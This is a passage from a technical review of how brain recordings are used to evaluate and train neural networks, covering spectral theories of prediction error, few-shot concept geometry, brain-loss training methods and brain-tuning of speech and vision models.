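Fitting an encoding model is also a learning task, in which the photographs are the examples and the neurons' responses are the labels. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) applied the same formula to this task, replacing vₖ² with the share of the neurons' variance that lies along the network's kth direction. The calculated errors closely matched the actual ones across 516 layers of 32 vision networks, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.90 for V1 and V2.

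Canatar and colleagues also used the formula to calculate how well a network would predict brain activity if it had the variances of one real network and the alignment of another. They found that a trained ResNet-50 predicted IT better than an untrained one almost entirely because of its alignment. The untrained network's variances fell much faster, but swapping them in made little difference.

Kong and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes predict V1 better and have exponents closer to V1's. In a similar swap between ordinary and robust networks, the robust network's alignment lowered the V1 error in every part of the network. The variances made almost no difference in the early layers and some in the later ones. The exponent was therefore probably not the main reason for the better predictions. Canatar and colleagues also found that effective dimension, which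 depends only on the variances, was not well correlated with how well a network predicted their recordings.

Two networks with the same total error can distribute it differently across directions. Canatar and colleagues describe this distribution with a radius and a dimension. If eₖ is the error that remains along the kth direction, the radius is √(Σ eₖ²), and the dimension is the effective dimension with these errors in place of the variances. The total error is the radius times the square root of the dimension. An error of 0.4 along one direction gives a radius of 0.4 and a dimension of 1, while four errors of 0.1 give a radius of 0.2 and a dimension of 4. For V2, V4 and IT, training a network reduced the total error and the radius but increased the dimension, which means the remaining error was spread over more directions.

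The theory also links predicting the brain to learning other tasks. Suppose the answer to a task is a weighted sum of the recorded neurons' responses. A readout trained on the task then gives the same weighted sum of the predictions that readouts trained on each neuron would give. So if a network can predict the neurons accurately from a given number of photographs, it can learn the task from about as many, as long as the weights don't have to be large.

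A standard brain score doesn't show how well a network would do with only a few examples. For V4 and IT, Canatar and colleagues fitted the regression on 1,920 images, enough for the regression to use fairly weak directions. They point out that the ranking of networks can change with the number of images. They also treated the neurons' responses as free of noise and had only one set of recordings each for V2, V4 and IT.

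### Learning a category from a few examples

People can usually recognise a coati after seeing a few photographs of one. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) worked out which properties of a representation make this possible in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. Their learner averages the activity for the m examples of each category to get a prototype, then assigns a new image to the category with the nearest prototype.

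For two categories a and b, the error on new images of a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mD) + O_b/m + O_a)

The symbols stand for four properties of the two clouds of points:

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by the average squared distance of a's points from their own centre. A larger signal makes the categories easier to separate.
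- R_b²/R_a² − 1, the bias, compares the spread of the clouds. If a is more spread out than b, its prototype is less reliable and the learner more often mistakes a for b.
- D is the effective dimension of a's cloud. A higher dimension reduces the error because random differences between images of a then tend to lie in different directions, so they rarely add up to a misleading similarity.
- O_a and O_b, the overlaps, measure how much each category varies along the line between the two centres.

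Suppose the two clouds are equally spread out, S is 0.5, and the overlaps are zero. With one example of each category, the error is about 21 percent if D is 10 and about 6 percent if D is 40. With five examples of each and D still at 10, it is about 4 percent.

More examples reduce every source of error except O_a. If images of a vary along the direction that separates the categories, this learner will keep making mistakes even with perfect prototypes. Factorisation is one way to avoid this. The formula also shows how the high-dimensional categories that Bonner and colleagues found in networks that match visual cortex well can be useful. However, Sorscher and colleagues cite other work showing that low-dimensional clouds let a readout separate a larger number of familiar categories, so the best dimension depends on the task.

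Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 new categories, using a ResNet-50 that had already learned 1,000 others. For pairs of new categories, the learner was right 92.0 percent of the time with one example of each and 98.6 percent with five. With an untrained network or raw pixels, accuracy was 50 to 65 percent. For some pairs, accuracy differed greatly between the two categories. With one example each of two flowers, the learner recognised 87 percent of new images of prairie gentian but only 44 percent of new images of plumbago, which is worse than guessing.

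They then used recordings from macaques that had seen 64 computer-generated objects. With five examples, accuracy was 69 percent using V4 responses and 84 percent using IT responses. On the same images, it was 80 percent using AlexNet, an older vision network, and 93 percent using ResNet-50. Making ResNet-50's geometry more like the recorded IT geometry may therefore not help with this task, although the recordings covered only 168 IT sites.

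The monkeys and the networks also reached their accuracy in different ways. In the networks, the dimension of the categories rose through the early layers, peaked around the layer that best predicts V4, and then fell. In the monkeys, it was lowest in V4 and rose again in IT. The overlaps were also larger in V4 than in the matching network layers, but a stronger signal in V4 made up for both differences. A network can therefore be the best available predictor of V4 and still have a very different geometry. The comparison used a simulated V1, so only the rise from V4 to IT comes entirely from recordings.

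*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) found only part of this pattern in people. The study used fMRI data from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 scenes. Few-shot accuracy improved across visual cortex mainly because the signal grew, whereas in the early layers of networks it improved because the dimension grew. The study found no late rise in dimension like the one in monkeys. This difference could be due to the species or to fMRI, which tends to underestimate the dimension because it averages over many neurons.

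St-Yves and colleagues also found that signal tends to fall as dimension rises. The averages of the two had a correlation of −0.86 across brain areas and network layers, and in the higher visual areas the two changes largely cancelled out. A brain-derived constraint could therefore change a network's geometry considerably without changing how well it learns new categories.

### When the features change

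All these results assume that the representation stays fixed while the readout learns. This may be realistic for some learning in brains. Bordelon and Pehlevan cite monkeys trained to detect motion, whose sensory area stayed the same while a later area changed. The assumption also holds for transfer learning that freezes a trained network and fits a new readout to its activity. It is less accurate when training on the new task also changes the network's earlier layers.

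Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, studied how the speed of learning depends on whether a network's features can change. In their simplified network, the error falls with training time t as t^(−β) when the features are fixed, where a smaller β means the task fits the initial representation less well. Letting the features change doesn't affect this rate for easy tasks, with β above 1, but for harder tasks the error then falls faster, as t^(−2β/(1+β)). With β = 0.2, halving the error requires training for 32 times as long with fixed features but only 8 times as long when they can change. Experiments with nonlinear networks supported the distinction between easy and hard tasks.

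When training can change the features, their initial geometry still affects which tasks are hard, but a poor fit between geometry and task does less harm. Any advantage from a brain-like geometry should therefore be easiest to see when the network is frozen and the new task has few examples. Training the whole network for a long time on the new task may shrink the advantage and undo the brain-like geometry.

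## How is brain data built into a network's training?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what it should do. At each step, the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the weights move a little in the direction that lowers it. Brain data usually enters as a second term in the loss:

L = L_task + α L_brain

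L_task measures errors on the ordinary task, such as naming objects. L_brain measures the mismatch between the network and the brain, and α sets how much that mismatch counts. Some studies start from a trained network and use L_brain alone.

### Predicting the responses

The most direct method attaches an encoding model to the network. If z is the activity of one layer and y holds the responses of p neurons or voxels to the same stimulus, a table of weights W, the readout, gives the prediction Wz, and the loss is

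L_brain = (1/p) ‖y − Wz‖²

Training then repeats these steps:

1. Give the network a stimulus that a person or animal has also seen or heard.
2. Calculate the prediction Wz and its error.
3. Pass the gradient back through W to the layer and to every layer before it, and update their weights.

After training, researchers discard W, and the network runs without any brain data.

The readout can be frozen or learned during the main training. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* fits it by ridge regression beforehand, then keeps it frozen while the network changes. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) trains the readout together with a network that is also learning to classify photographs.

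Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) also used a learned readout in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*. They gave a trained speech network 16-second stretches of a story, averaged its output over each stretch, and predicted the fMRI responses from the average. Because blood flow lags behind speech, they modelled each response as spread over ten seconds.

Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, replaced the squared error with a correlation. They correlate the predicted and recorded patterns across voxels at each moment, mainly because this made training faster. But they judge the finished network by how well it predicts each voxel over time, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee a better score. After every pass through the data, they therefore discard the readout, fit a new one by ridge regression and test it on two stories left out of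 training. They keep the version of the network that does best on this test.

Refitting the readout after training can also help. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained a readout and a network together, then recalculated the readout exactly. The recalculation alone raised the correlation with fMRI responses from 0.320 to 0.326.

### Which directions a readout can change

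A short derivation shows what a response-prediction loss can and cannot change directly. For one stimulus and a frozen W, take the loss ½‖y − Wz‖². Its gradient with respect to the layer's activity is

∂L/∂z = −Wᵀ(y − Wz)

W has one row for each neuron or voxel, so multiplying Wᵀ by the error gives a weighted sum of those rows. The gradient therefore always lies in the row space of W, the set of all such sums. If a direction u is at right angles to every row, then Wu = 0. Moving the activity along u changes none of the predictions, so the gradient has no component in that direction.

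Suppose a layer has three units and the readout predicts one voxel as the sum of the first two. If the prediction is too low, the gradient pushes both of those units up by the same amount. It doesn't change the third unit or the difference between the first two, even if that difference is wrong.

With 768 units and a readout of rank 20, the row space has 20 dimensions, and the other 748 directions get no direct push. A rank of 20 is realistic, since Paris and Finn needed only that many directions to predict the Podcast recordings. An ordinary ridge readout for thousands of voxels usually has full rank, but most of its directions may be weak. For the same error, the push along each direction is proportional to its strength in W, so weak directions get less.

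The other 748 directions can still change indirectly, because the same weights produce the activity in all directions. Suppose z = Ah, where h is the previous layer's activity and A holds the weights between the two layers. A gradient step on A moves z only within the row space of W. But a step on earlier weights changes h, which can move z through A in any direction the layer can produce. The brain loss doesn't control whether these indirect changes make activity in the other directions more like the brain's.

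A learned readout's row space shifts during training, so the loss can affect more directions over time. However, the readout can also reduce the loss without any change in the network. Freezing the readout forces all the improvement to come from the network, but only along directions the original readout used. Moussa and colleagues let the readout learn twice as fast as the network's own layers.

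### Matching similarities

Similarity matching needs no readout. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used it to make an image classifier more like mouse V1. For each pair of images i and j, they computed the cosine similarity of the two activity patterns, after subtracting the average pattern, in both the network and the brain. The loss for the pair is

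[arctanh(Sᵢⱼ network) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ brain)]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so mistaking a similarity of 0.8 for 0.9 adds about 13 times as much to the loss as mistaking 0.1 for 0.2. Li and colleagues note that the loss is close to CKA when the similarities are not extreme. Another option is to use 1 − CKA as the loss.

The gradient is easiest to see with plain dot products. If the loss is the sum of (zᵢ·zⱼ − Kᵢⱼ)² over all pairs, where K holds the brain's similarities, the gradient for stimulus i is

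4 Σⱼ (zᵢ·zⱼ − Kᵢⱼ) zⱼ

Each training step moves the point for stimulus i towards the points it should resemble more and away from those it should resemble less. The points can move in any direction in which the layer is already active, so no readout limits them to 20 directions. Rotating all the points together leaves the loss unchanged, so the method constrains how the stimuli are arranged relative to one another without tying any unit to a particular neuron.

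The network with features a, b and c shows how the two methods differ. The brain area codes only a and b, and the network already predicts its responses perfectly, so a response-prediction loss would not change the network. Similarity matching would weaken c, because c separates stimuli that evoke similar responses in the brain area. This would raise reverse predictivity, but it would be harmful if the task needs c and the recordings lack it only because the electrodes missed the neurons that code it.

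Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, object that an earlier version of the method forced a whole network layer to resemble about 100 monkey neurons, which responded to only part of the visual field. That version also could not give noisy neurons less weight. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling each neuron's responses by its signal-to-noise ratio.

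### Aligning a subspace

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) requires only some directions to match. Pirlot and colleagues passed the network's activity and the monkey's responses through two small helper networks, each with ten outputs, and trained all three networks to raise the average of the ten canonical correlations. This loss doesn't penalize the network for features that the neurons lack, and the helper networks can capture nonlinear relations between the two systems. But the helper networks can also raise the correlations without any change in the main network, much as a learned readout can.

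Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, applied CCA to networks that move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Their brain data came from the motor cortex of three macaques reaching for targets. They prepared it and used it as follows:

1. Average the recordings for each of 36 kinds of reach and keep the 12 strongest directions of activity.
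2. Within these, keep the four-dimensional subspace that best predicts the hand's position and velocity.
3. At each training step, match the network's activity to this subspace across 28 kinds of reach and 40 moments in each.
4. Subtract α times the average canonical correlation from the reaching error, and update the network to lower the result.

The similarity score is the average of 12 correlations, but the brain data varies in only four directions, so the score can't go much above 4/12. Adding 0.01 to the variance in every direction before computing the correlations keeps a perfectly matching direction with very little variance from counting as much as one with high variance. A direction whose variance is 0.01 counts only about 71 percent as much as it otherwise would, so the network can improve its score by increasing the variance of the directions it shares with the brain.

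### Weighting examples and matching a statistic

Brain data can also change how much each training example matters, as in the experiment by Fong and colleagues. A simple loss of this kind is

L = Σᵢ (1 + cᵢ) ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the classification error on photograph i, and cᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how clearly brain activity showed the photograph's category. Photographs with cᵢ = 1 count twice as much as those with cᵢ = 0. The brain data provide only one number per photograph, so this loss does not directly constrain how the network arranges its activity.

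Nassar and colleagues used no recordings in training, only a statistic from the mouse data, the spectral exponent of about 1. For a layer with N units and variances λₙ, they add the penalty

(β/N) Σ [(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)]

where β sets the strength and the sum starts at the tenth variance, roughly where the power law begins in mouse V1. The targets γₙ fall as 1/n and start from the network's own tenth variance. The second term adds an extra penalty for variances above the target, because a slow decay makes the code less smooth. A variance 20 percent too high costs 0.24, while one 20 percent too low costs 0.04.

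Estimating the variances takes more images per step than the layer has units, so a layer of 2,000 units needed 3,000 images. To save time, Nassar and colleagues found the principal directions once per pass through the training data and measured the variance along those fixed directions at each step.

This method works with any stimuli, including the handwritten digits in that study. But it constrains only how variance is spread across directions, not which information each direction carries. The brain's exponent also may not be the best target. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) found that exponents of about 2 to 3 worked better for dense networks, in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

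### Pairing layers with brain areas

The studies that trained on recordings made these choices:

| Study | Layer and brain area | Readout | Task loss | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multimodal Scaling Laws* | Best-predicting layer for each visual area | Frozen | Image labels | All, or low-rank updates |
| Safarani and colleagues | Fifth convolutional layer, V1 | Learned | Image labels | All |
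| Moussa and colleagues | Last layer, language and auditory areas | Learned | None | Transformer layers |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | Ninth layer, whole cortex | Learned | None | Low-rank updates |
| Ying and colleagues | Layer 32, whole cortex | Learned, then refitted | None | Low-rank updates |
| Li and colleagues | Mixture of five layers, V1 | None | Image labels | All |
| Pirlot and colleagues | First area of the network, V1 | Two helper networks | Image labels | All |
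| Kapitonova and Ball | Internal state, motor cortex | None | Reaching error | All |

The choice of layer matters because the brain loss trains only that layer and the ones before it. Later layers receive altered input, and any task loss can train them to undo the change. Most of the studies chose the layer in advance. Li and colleagues learned the choice during training by averaging the similarities from five layers, using learned weights that add up to 1. One layer near the start of the network usually ended up with most of the weight.

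Large brain areas can dominate the loss when every voxel counts equally. Auditory cortex makes up only about 1 to 3 percent of the voxels in the recordings that Vattikonda and colleagues used, so they trained separate networks on auditory cortex alone to give it more influence. *Multimodal Scaling Laws* instead divides each area's error by its number of recording sites.

### Balancing the task and the brain

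The images shown to animals often have no labels for the task, so many studies alternate between training on these images and training on a separate labelled set. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of each, which roughly doubled the training time. Pirlot and colleagues had brain responses to only 956 images, and went through them 20 times for each pass through the labelled photographs.

Most studies try several fixed values of α. Kapitonova and Ball tested 40 and raised the brain loss gradually to full strength over the first 60 of 700 updates. Safarani and colleagues let training set the balance, using the loss

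L_task/σ₁² + L_brain/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are learned along with the weights. For given losses, the best values are σ₁² = 2L_task and σ₂² = L_brain. Each loss then has a weight of one over twice its own size, so a 10 percent reduction in either counts the same, whatever units they use. This makes the losses comparable, but equal influence isn't necessarily best for the task.

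Training without a task loss does not directly preserve what the network has already learned. To limit forgetting, Moussa and colleagues use small weight updates and stop training once predictions of brain activity for separate stories no longer improve.

### Combining several people's data

Two people's voxels don't correspond one to one, so Moussa et al. and Vattikonda et al. train a separate network for each person. *Multimodal Scaling Laws* and Ying et al. share one network between people and give each person a separate readout. The loss can then affect every direction in the network's representation that any readout uses. Four readouts of rank 20 could use up to 80 directions, or far fewer if people share most of them. When Ying et al. trained on three people and refitted only the readout for a fourth, they kept 97 percent of the improvement.

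Other methods merge the recordings before training. Li and colleagues averaged the similarity matrices from eight scans, which requires the scans to share the same images but not the same neurons. Pirlot and colleagues kept the 80 strongest directions from each of ten sessions and treated all 800 as one population. For two of their monkeys, Kapitonova and Ball aligned the sessions with Procrustes rotations, then averaged them.

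### Full and low-rank updates

Brain datasets are small compared with the number of weights in a large network, so updating every weight risks fitting noise. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original table of weights, M, and trains only two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it to give M + BA. For a 768 by 768 table and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Vattikonda and colleagues adapted three such tables in each of nine layers, training about 166,000 numbers in all.

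The readout's rank limits the directions in which the loss directly pushes the network's activity, while LoRA's rank separately limits how each weight matrix can change. Small changes to many matrices, with nonlinear steps between them, can move the activity in far more than four directions.

LoRA often does about as well as updating all of a network's weights. Ying and colleagues found that it predicted fMRI responses as well as full updates or slightly better, with about 1/330 as many trainable parameters. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws*, full updates improved brain prediction more on average (0.0059 against 0.0042), but LoRA did better in 21 of 48 comparisons.

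### Training on predicted responses

Several studies first fit a separate model, a predictor, to the recordings, then train the network using the predictor's responses as targets instead of the recordings themselves.

One reason is that the responses are noisy. If the noise is independent and has the same variance as the signal, the measured similarity between two single responses averages about half its true value and varies from one showing to the next. Li and colleagues showed the mice most of the images only once. They trained a small network to predict the responses from the image, the mouse's running speed, and its pupil's position and size, so that they could separate the effects of the image from those of movement.

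For 100 images that the mice had seen ten times, similarities from single responses had a correlation of 0.39 with reliable values averaged over the repeats, while the predictor's similarities had a correlation of 0.73. The researchers then used the predictor's similarities for the 5,000 images shown once. Training directly on the noisy similarities made the classifier less resistant to image noise than training on the predictor's similarities.

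A predictor can also supply targets for images that no animal has seen. Safarani and colleagues recorded 458 V1 neurons while two monkeys looked at about 24,000 images. They used a predictor fitted to these recordings to generate responses to all 100,000 images in their classification set, so every labelled image also had a brain target.

The network then learns from predicted brain activity, including the predictor's mistakes, and misses whatever the predictor failed to capture. Some of what it learns may also be available without brain data. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found a correlation of 0.83 between the similarities from Li and colleagues' predictor and similarities computed directly from the images' pixels.

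## What changes inside a network when brain data constrains it?

Training a network with a brain loss makes its activity predict the recordings better or resemble them more closely. A speech network could improve in this way by representing word meanings more clearly or by following the voice's pitch and loudness more closely, and the loss might fall by the same amount either way. To find out what changed, researchers compare each layer before and after the training, mostly with probes and counts of dimensions.

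Speech suits this kind of comparison because the order in which the brain processes it is fairly well known. The primary auditory regions respond mainly to the sound itself, and the late language regions, spread over the temporal, frontal and parietal lobes, respond to what is said. A network that processed speech in the same order would carry acoustic information in its early layers and linguistic information in its late ones.

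### More meaning and less sound in the later layers

Vattikonda and colleagues made BrainWavLM by brain-tuning WavLM, a network that had learned from unlabelled speech by filling in hidden stretches and removing background noise. They used fMRI data from three people who had each listened to 94 to 103 stories, or about 18 to 20 hours. The network received two seconds of sound at a time, and they applied the brain loss to its ninth layer.

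They then trained two ridge probes on every layer up to the ninth. The acoustic probe predicted how much energy the sound had in each frequency band. The semantic probe predicted the 300-dimensional GloVe vector of the word being spoken. They trained both probes on 26 stories and tested them on three stories that had not been used to adjust the network's weights.

Semantic scores rose substantially, most of all in the deeper layers, while acoustic scores fell in the later layers. Brain-tuning used no transcripts or word boundaries, so the fMRI responses were the network's only new source of information about words.

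"Semantic" has a narrow meaning here. GloVe ignores context, so a probe can score well by identifying a word without capturing what it means in that sentence. Two seconds of speech also contain only a few words. The result shows that word-level information became easier to read, but it does not show that the network understands stories better.

Moussa and colleagues separated sound from meaning more directly by comparing a word's distance from a similar-sounding word with its distance from a word related in meaning. For "divine", these could be "divide" and "god". In ordinary speech networks, the similar-sounding word tends to be closer. Brain-tuning brought the word related in meaning relatively closer.

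They also tested what the match with the brain depends on. They predicted the network's activity from a simple property of the speech, such as its power spectrum or the mouth movements that produce each sound, subtracted the prediction, and fitted a new encoding model to the remainder. If the brain score drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the property accounts for 75 percent of the original score. In the language regions, removing these properties lowered the score by a smaller percentage after brain-tuning than before it. More of the match therefore depends on something else, though not necessarily on meaning, because the subtraction removes only what a linear map can predict from the chosen properties.

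### The choice of brain region changes the result

Brain-tuning on the whole cortex raised BrainWavLM's average prediction score by 12.5 percent, but the score fell in early auditory cortex and some other low-level areas. Vattikonda and colleagues suspected that the many voxels responding to meaning had dominated the loss, since only 1 to 3 percent of voxels lie in auditory cortex.

To test this, they trained two more networks for each person, one on auditory cortex alone and one on everything else. Leaving out auditory cortex made no significant difference anywhere, as one would expect if its voxels had had little influence in the first place. Training on auditory cortex alone did make a difference:

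| Recordings used for brain-tuning | Gain within auditory cortex | Gain in the rest of the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | 4 percent | 13 percent |
| Auditory cortex only | 5.5 percent | 11 percent |

The 4 percent gain seems to conflict with the reported drop in early auditory cortex, but the gain is an average over all of auditory cortex, and the losses were presumably local.

Probing also showed that the middle layers of the networks trained on auditory cortex alone became more acoustic than they were before brain-tuning. So brain data makes a speech network more semantic when semantic voxels dominate the recordings, but a different choice of voxels can make the same network more acoustic.

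More surprisingly, training on auditory cortex alone produced most of the gain in other regions. Vattikonda and colleagues conclude that features learned from a low-level area also help to predict higher-level ones. Alternatively, part of the gain may not depend much on which voxels supply the targets. Training on one hemisphere improved predictions by a similar amount in both hemispheres, which fits either explanation.

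The changes also carried over between people, so brain-tuning evidently does more than fit the quirks of one brain. A network tuned on one person improved the average prediction for each of the others by at least 7 percent, although the gains within auditory cortex were only 1 to 6 percent. In one case, tuning on one person's auditory cortex improved predictions of another person's auditory cortex more than predictions of the first person's.

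Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, found a similar trade-off when they trained one network on several people's recordings. Its predictions of brain activity improved across much of the frontal and parietal lobes but got slightly worse in auditory cortex. Part of that decline is due to averaging the scores over the upper-middle and later layers, which carry less acoustic information.

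### Comparison with a language network as the teacher

Vattikonda and colleagues also trained WavLM to reproduce the activity of LLaMA 33B, a large language model given the transcripts of the stories. This training provided WavLM with rich information about word meanings without using brain data.

Brain data and a language network with 33 billion weights, used as teachers, had similar effects on the probe scores. Semantic scores were about equal by the ninth layer, though brain-tuning raised them more evenly across the earlier layers and reduced acoustic scores somewhat more. Less than 20 hours of noisy fMRI per person therefore gave the network roughly as much readable word-level information as the language network did. That is impressive for fMRI, but it also means that brain data isn't needed to produce this kind of change.

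Brain-tuning improved prediction of brain activity by 12.5 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for LLaMA. Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain more relevant semantic content. A 1.4-point lead across three people is weak evidence for that, especially because the brain-tuned networks had already trained on those people's brain responses.

### From sound to meaning across the layers

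In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), Moussa and Toneva asked whether brain-tuning makes the order of a network's layers more like the order of processing in the brain. They tuned separate copies of two 12-layer speech networks, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, for each of eight people. The tuning used 25 of the 27 stories each person had listened to.

Ordinary training leaves the layers of these networks without a clear order. The upper-middle layers best predict activity in language regions, and the last layers do about as badly as the first. The same layer best predicts activity in both the language regions and the primary auditory regions.

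Moussa and Toneva measured how well each layer predicted activity in both kinds of region. They also trained probes for four tasks on recordings unrelated to the stories: describing the sound's frequency spectrum, recognising which of 35 command words someone had spoken, detecting which of 39 speech sounds occurred in a clip, and classifying a sentence by type. The three sentence types come from a standard speech collection: sentences that bring out dialects, sentences that contain many combinations of sounds, and sentences with more natural variety.

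| Test | Best layers before brain-tuning | Best layers after brain-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting language regions | Upper-middle | Late |
| Predicting primary auditory regions | Middle, with early layers close behind | Much the same |
| Frequency spectrum | Early and middle | Early and middle |
| Command word | Not the last layers | Little change |
| Speech sounds | Upper-middle | Late |
| Sentence type | Upper-middle | Late |

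Late layers also became slightly worse at predicting the frequency spectrum and activity in auditory regions. This did little harm, since the early layers still carried the acoustic information. Brain-tuning separated functions that the ordinary networks combined in the same few layers.

The command words are an exception. Moussa and Toneva suggest that the networks were already good at this task, or that simple cues, such as the number of sounds in each word, are enough to tell the 35 words apart. They also point out that recognising a word may help to identify its sounds, in which case word information would belong in earlier layers than sound information. If so, the tasks do not follow a simple order from sound to meaning, and it is harder to say which arrangement of layers would count as brain-like.

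None of the four tasks tests meaning directly, either. Speech sounds are phonetic, and the sentence types reflect how the collection was put together. The argument for calling the last two tasks semantic is that, in the earlier study by Moussa and colleagues, training a speech network to reproduce a text network's activity helped with exactly those two. The late layers also become better at predicting language regions, which is better evidence for a shift towards meaning.

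Even that rise has a more ordinary explanation. The brain loss was applied to the network's output, and most of the voxels came from language regions, so training pushed the last layer most directly to predict those voxels. Before brain-tuning, the last layers helped fill in hidden stretches of sound, which may be why they carried so little linguistic information. Almost any linguistic target might have produced the same rise. A fairly simple test would be to attach the brain loss to a middle layer and check whether the order remained.

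Some evidence suggests that other targets do have this effect. *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026) compared a speech network before and after further training to recognise speech. After the training, acoustic features dominated layers 1 to 5 and linguistic features dominated layers 6 to 11, an earlier switch than before. Similarity to the speech envelope, the slow rise and fall in loudness, also dropped in layers 2 to 11. Training on an ordinary engineering task can therefore produce a progression from acoustic to linguistic features across layers.

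The network's layers match the brain's stages only by location, with early layers matching auditory regions and late layers matching language regions. fMRI is too slow to show whether the brain passes through those stages at a corresponding pace.

### Steering a vision network's eigenspectrum

Brain-tuning changes many properties of a network at once, so it is hard to tell which change improved its match to brain activity. In *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski instead tried to change one geometric property, the spectral exponent, and measure the effect on the match. They trained vision networks towards a chosen exponent and used brain recordings only to score the finished networks.

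They trained a ResNet-50 with the SimCLR method on a subset of ImageNet with 100 photographs from each of 1,000 categories. To the ordinary loss they added the penalty

λ |α − α̂|

where α is the exponent at one late layer, α̂ is the target and λ sets the strength. At each step they fitted α to the fifth to fifteenth variances in the current batch of images. The first target was about 1, the value reported for visual cortex, and they then tried others, all higher than the exponent of the unpenalised baseline network. Weak penalties often missed the target, so they grouped the networks by the exponent each one actually reached.

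The scores are based on responses to 3,200 images at 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, averaged over 50 presentations of each image. At λ = 3, reverse predictivity rose from 12 percent in the baseline to 29 percent in the networks with the highest exponents, between 1.2 and 1.6. The harmonic mean of forward and reverse predictivity, 2FR/(F + R), rose from about 20 percent to 31 percent.

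Forward predictivity fell by an amount the paper calls modest. It gives no overall figure, but its other scores imply a drop from about 60 to about 33. The first estimate comes from a reverse score of 12 and a combined score of 20, and the second from a reverse score of 29 and a combined score of 31. The first is very sensitive to rounding and could be as low as 45, but even then the networks would have lost at least a fifth of their forward predictivity, which seems more than modest. The combined score still rose because it depends mostly on whichever direction is weaker.

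Forward predictivity varied more with the strength of the penalty than with the exponent. At a given strength, networks with quite different exponents predicted IT about equally well, so the penalty must have changed something besides the exponent.

Networks that trained with the penalty but ended up near the baseline's exponent had worse reverse predictivity than the baseline. The penalty therefore probably doesn't raise reverse predictivity without a change in the exponent. Gains appeared only when the exponent rose, and they had to outweigh some harm from the penalty itself.

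Reverse predictivity kept improving as the exponent rose above 1, the value found in visual cortex, so copying that value did not give the best match. These results don't seem to show a network improving because its geometry became more like the brain's.

### Common and unique units after steering

Kostousov and colleagues also separately analyzed the fifth of units that IT predicted best (the common units) and the fifth it predicted worst (the unique units). Among the common units, reverse predictivity reached 45 percent at the highest exponents, while forward predictivity fell to 37 percent. At intermediate exponents, the two were about equal. The unique units also became easier to predict, but by much less.

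They take this as a sign that steering reorganises the part of the representation that the network already shares with the brain. That may be right, but they selected the common units separately in each network, using the same reverse score that they then reported. The comparison shows that the best-predicted fifth of units in a steered network is better predicted than the best-predicted fifth in an ordinary one, but it doesn't track how particular units change.

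Effective dimension fell as the exponent rose. This is almost true by definition, since both are computed from the eigenspectrum. The fall confirms that the steering worked on the test images as well as in training, but it is not separate evidence about why the match improved.

The fall in dimension suggests a simple reason for the rise in reverse predictivity. With 168 recording sites, a linear regression can draw on at most 168 directions of brain activity. If a network's units vary along fewer directions, and brain activity carries some trace of those directions, the units become easier to predict. In an extreme case, every unit could signal only whether the image contains a face. IT activity would then predict every unit well, but the network would be a very poor model of IT. The loss in forward predictivity suggests that something similar may have happened to a lesser degree. The study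 did not measure how well the steered networks recognise objects, which would help to show whether they had lost useful information.

The experiment covered one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings.

### Why one dimension can rise while another falls

Cheng and colleagues found that brain-tuning raised the intrinsic dimension of WavLM's ninth layer. Steering, by contrast, lowered the effective dimension of the SimCLR networks. At first sight, a better match with the brain goes with more dimensions in speech models and fewer in vision models.

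Effective dimension and intrinsic dimension describe different parts of the geometry, so one training run could change them in opposite directions. Effective dimension depends mainly on the few directions with the most variance. The intrinsic dimension estimate for WavLM's ninth layer depends only on how far each point lies from its two nearest neighbours. For example, a cloud of points with variances of 4, 3 and 3 has an effective dimension of 2.9 and an intrinsic dimension of 3. If training turned it into a cloud with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of ten others, the effective dimension would fall to 1.2, while the intrinsic dimension, given enough points, would rise to 11.

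The studies also improved different kinds of match between network and brain. Brain-tuning trains a network to predict brain recordings. If the network lacks a feature that the brain represents, gaining it lowers the loss, while features that the brain lacks don't raise the loss unless they interfere with prediction. Brain-tuning therefore favours adding features. Reverse predictivity measures how well brain activity predicts the network's activity, so improving it favours removing or weakening features that brain activity can't predict.

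The results are compatible, but they don't yet support a common account because nobody has reported both kinds of dimension and both directions of prediction for the same networks before and after brain-tuning. The speech estimate may also reflect local noise. Cheng and colleagues warn that this can happen when a count is based on very close neighbours, and the speech estimate uses two, the smallest number their method allows.

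### What probes and dimension counts leave open

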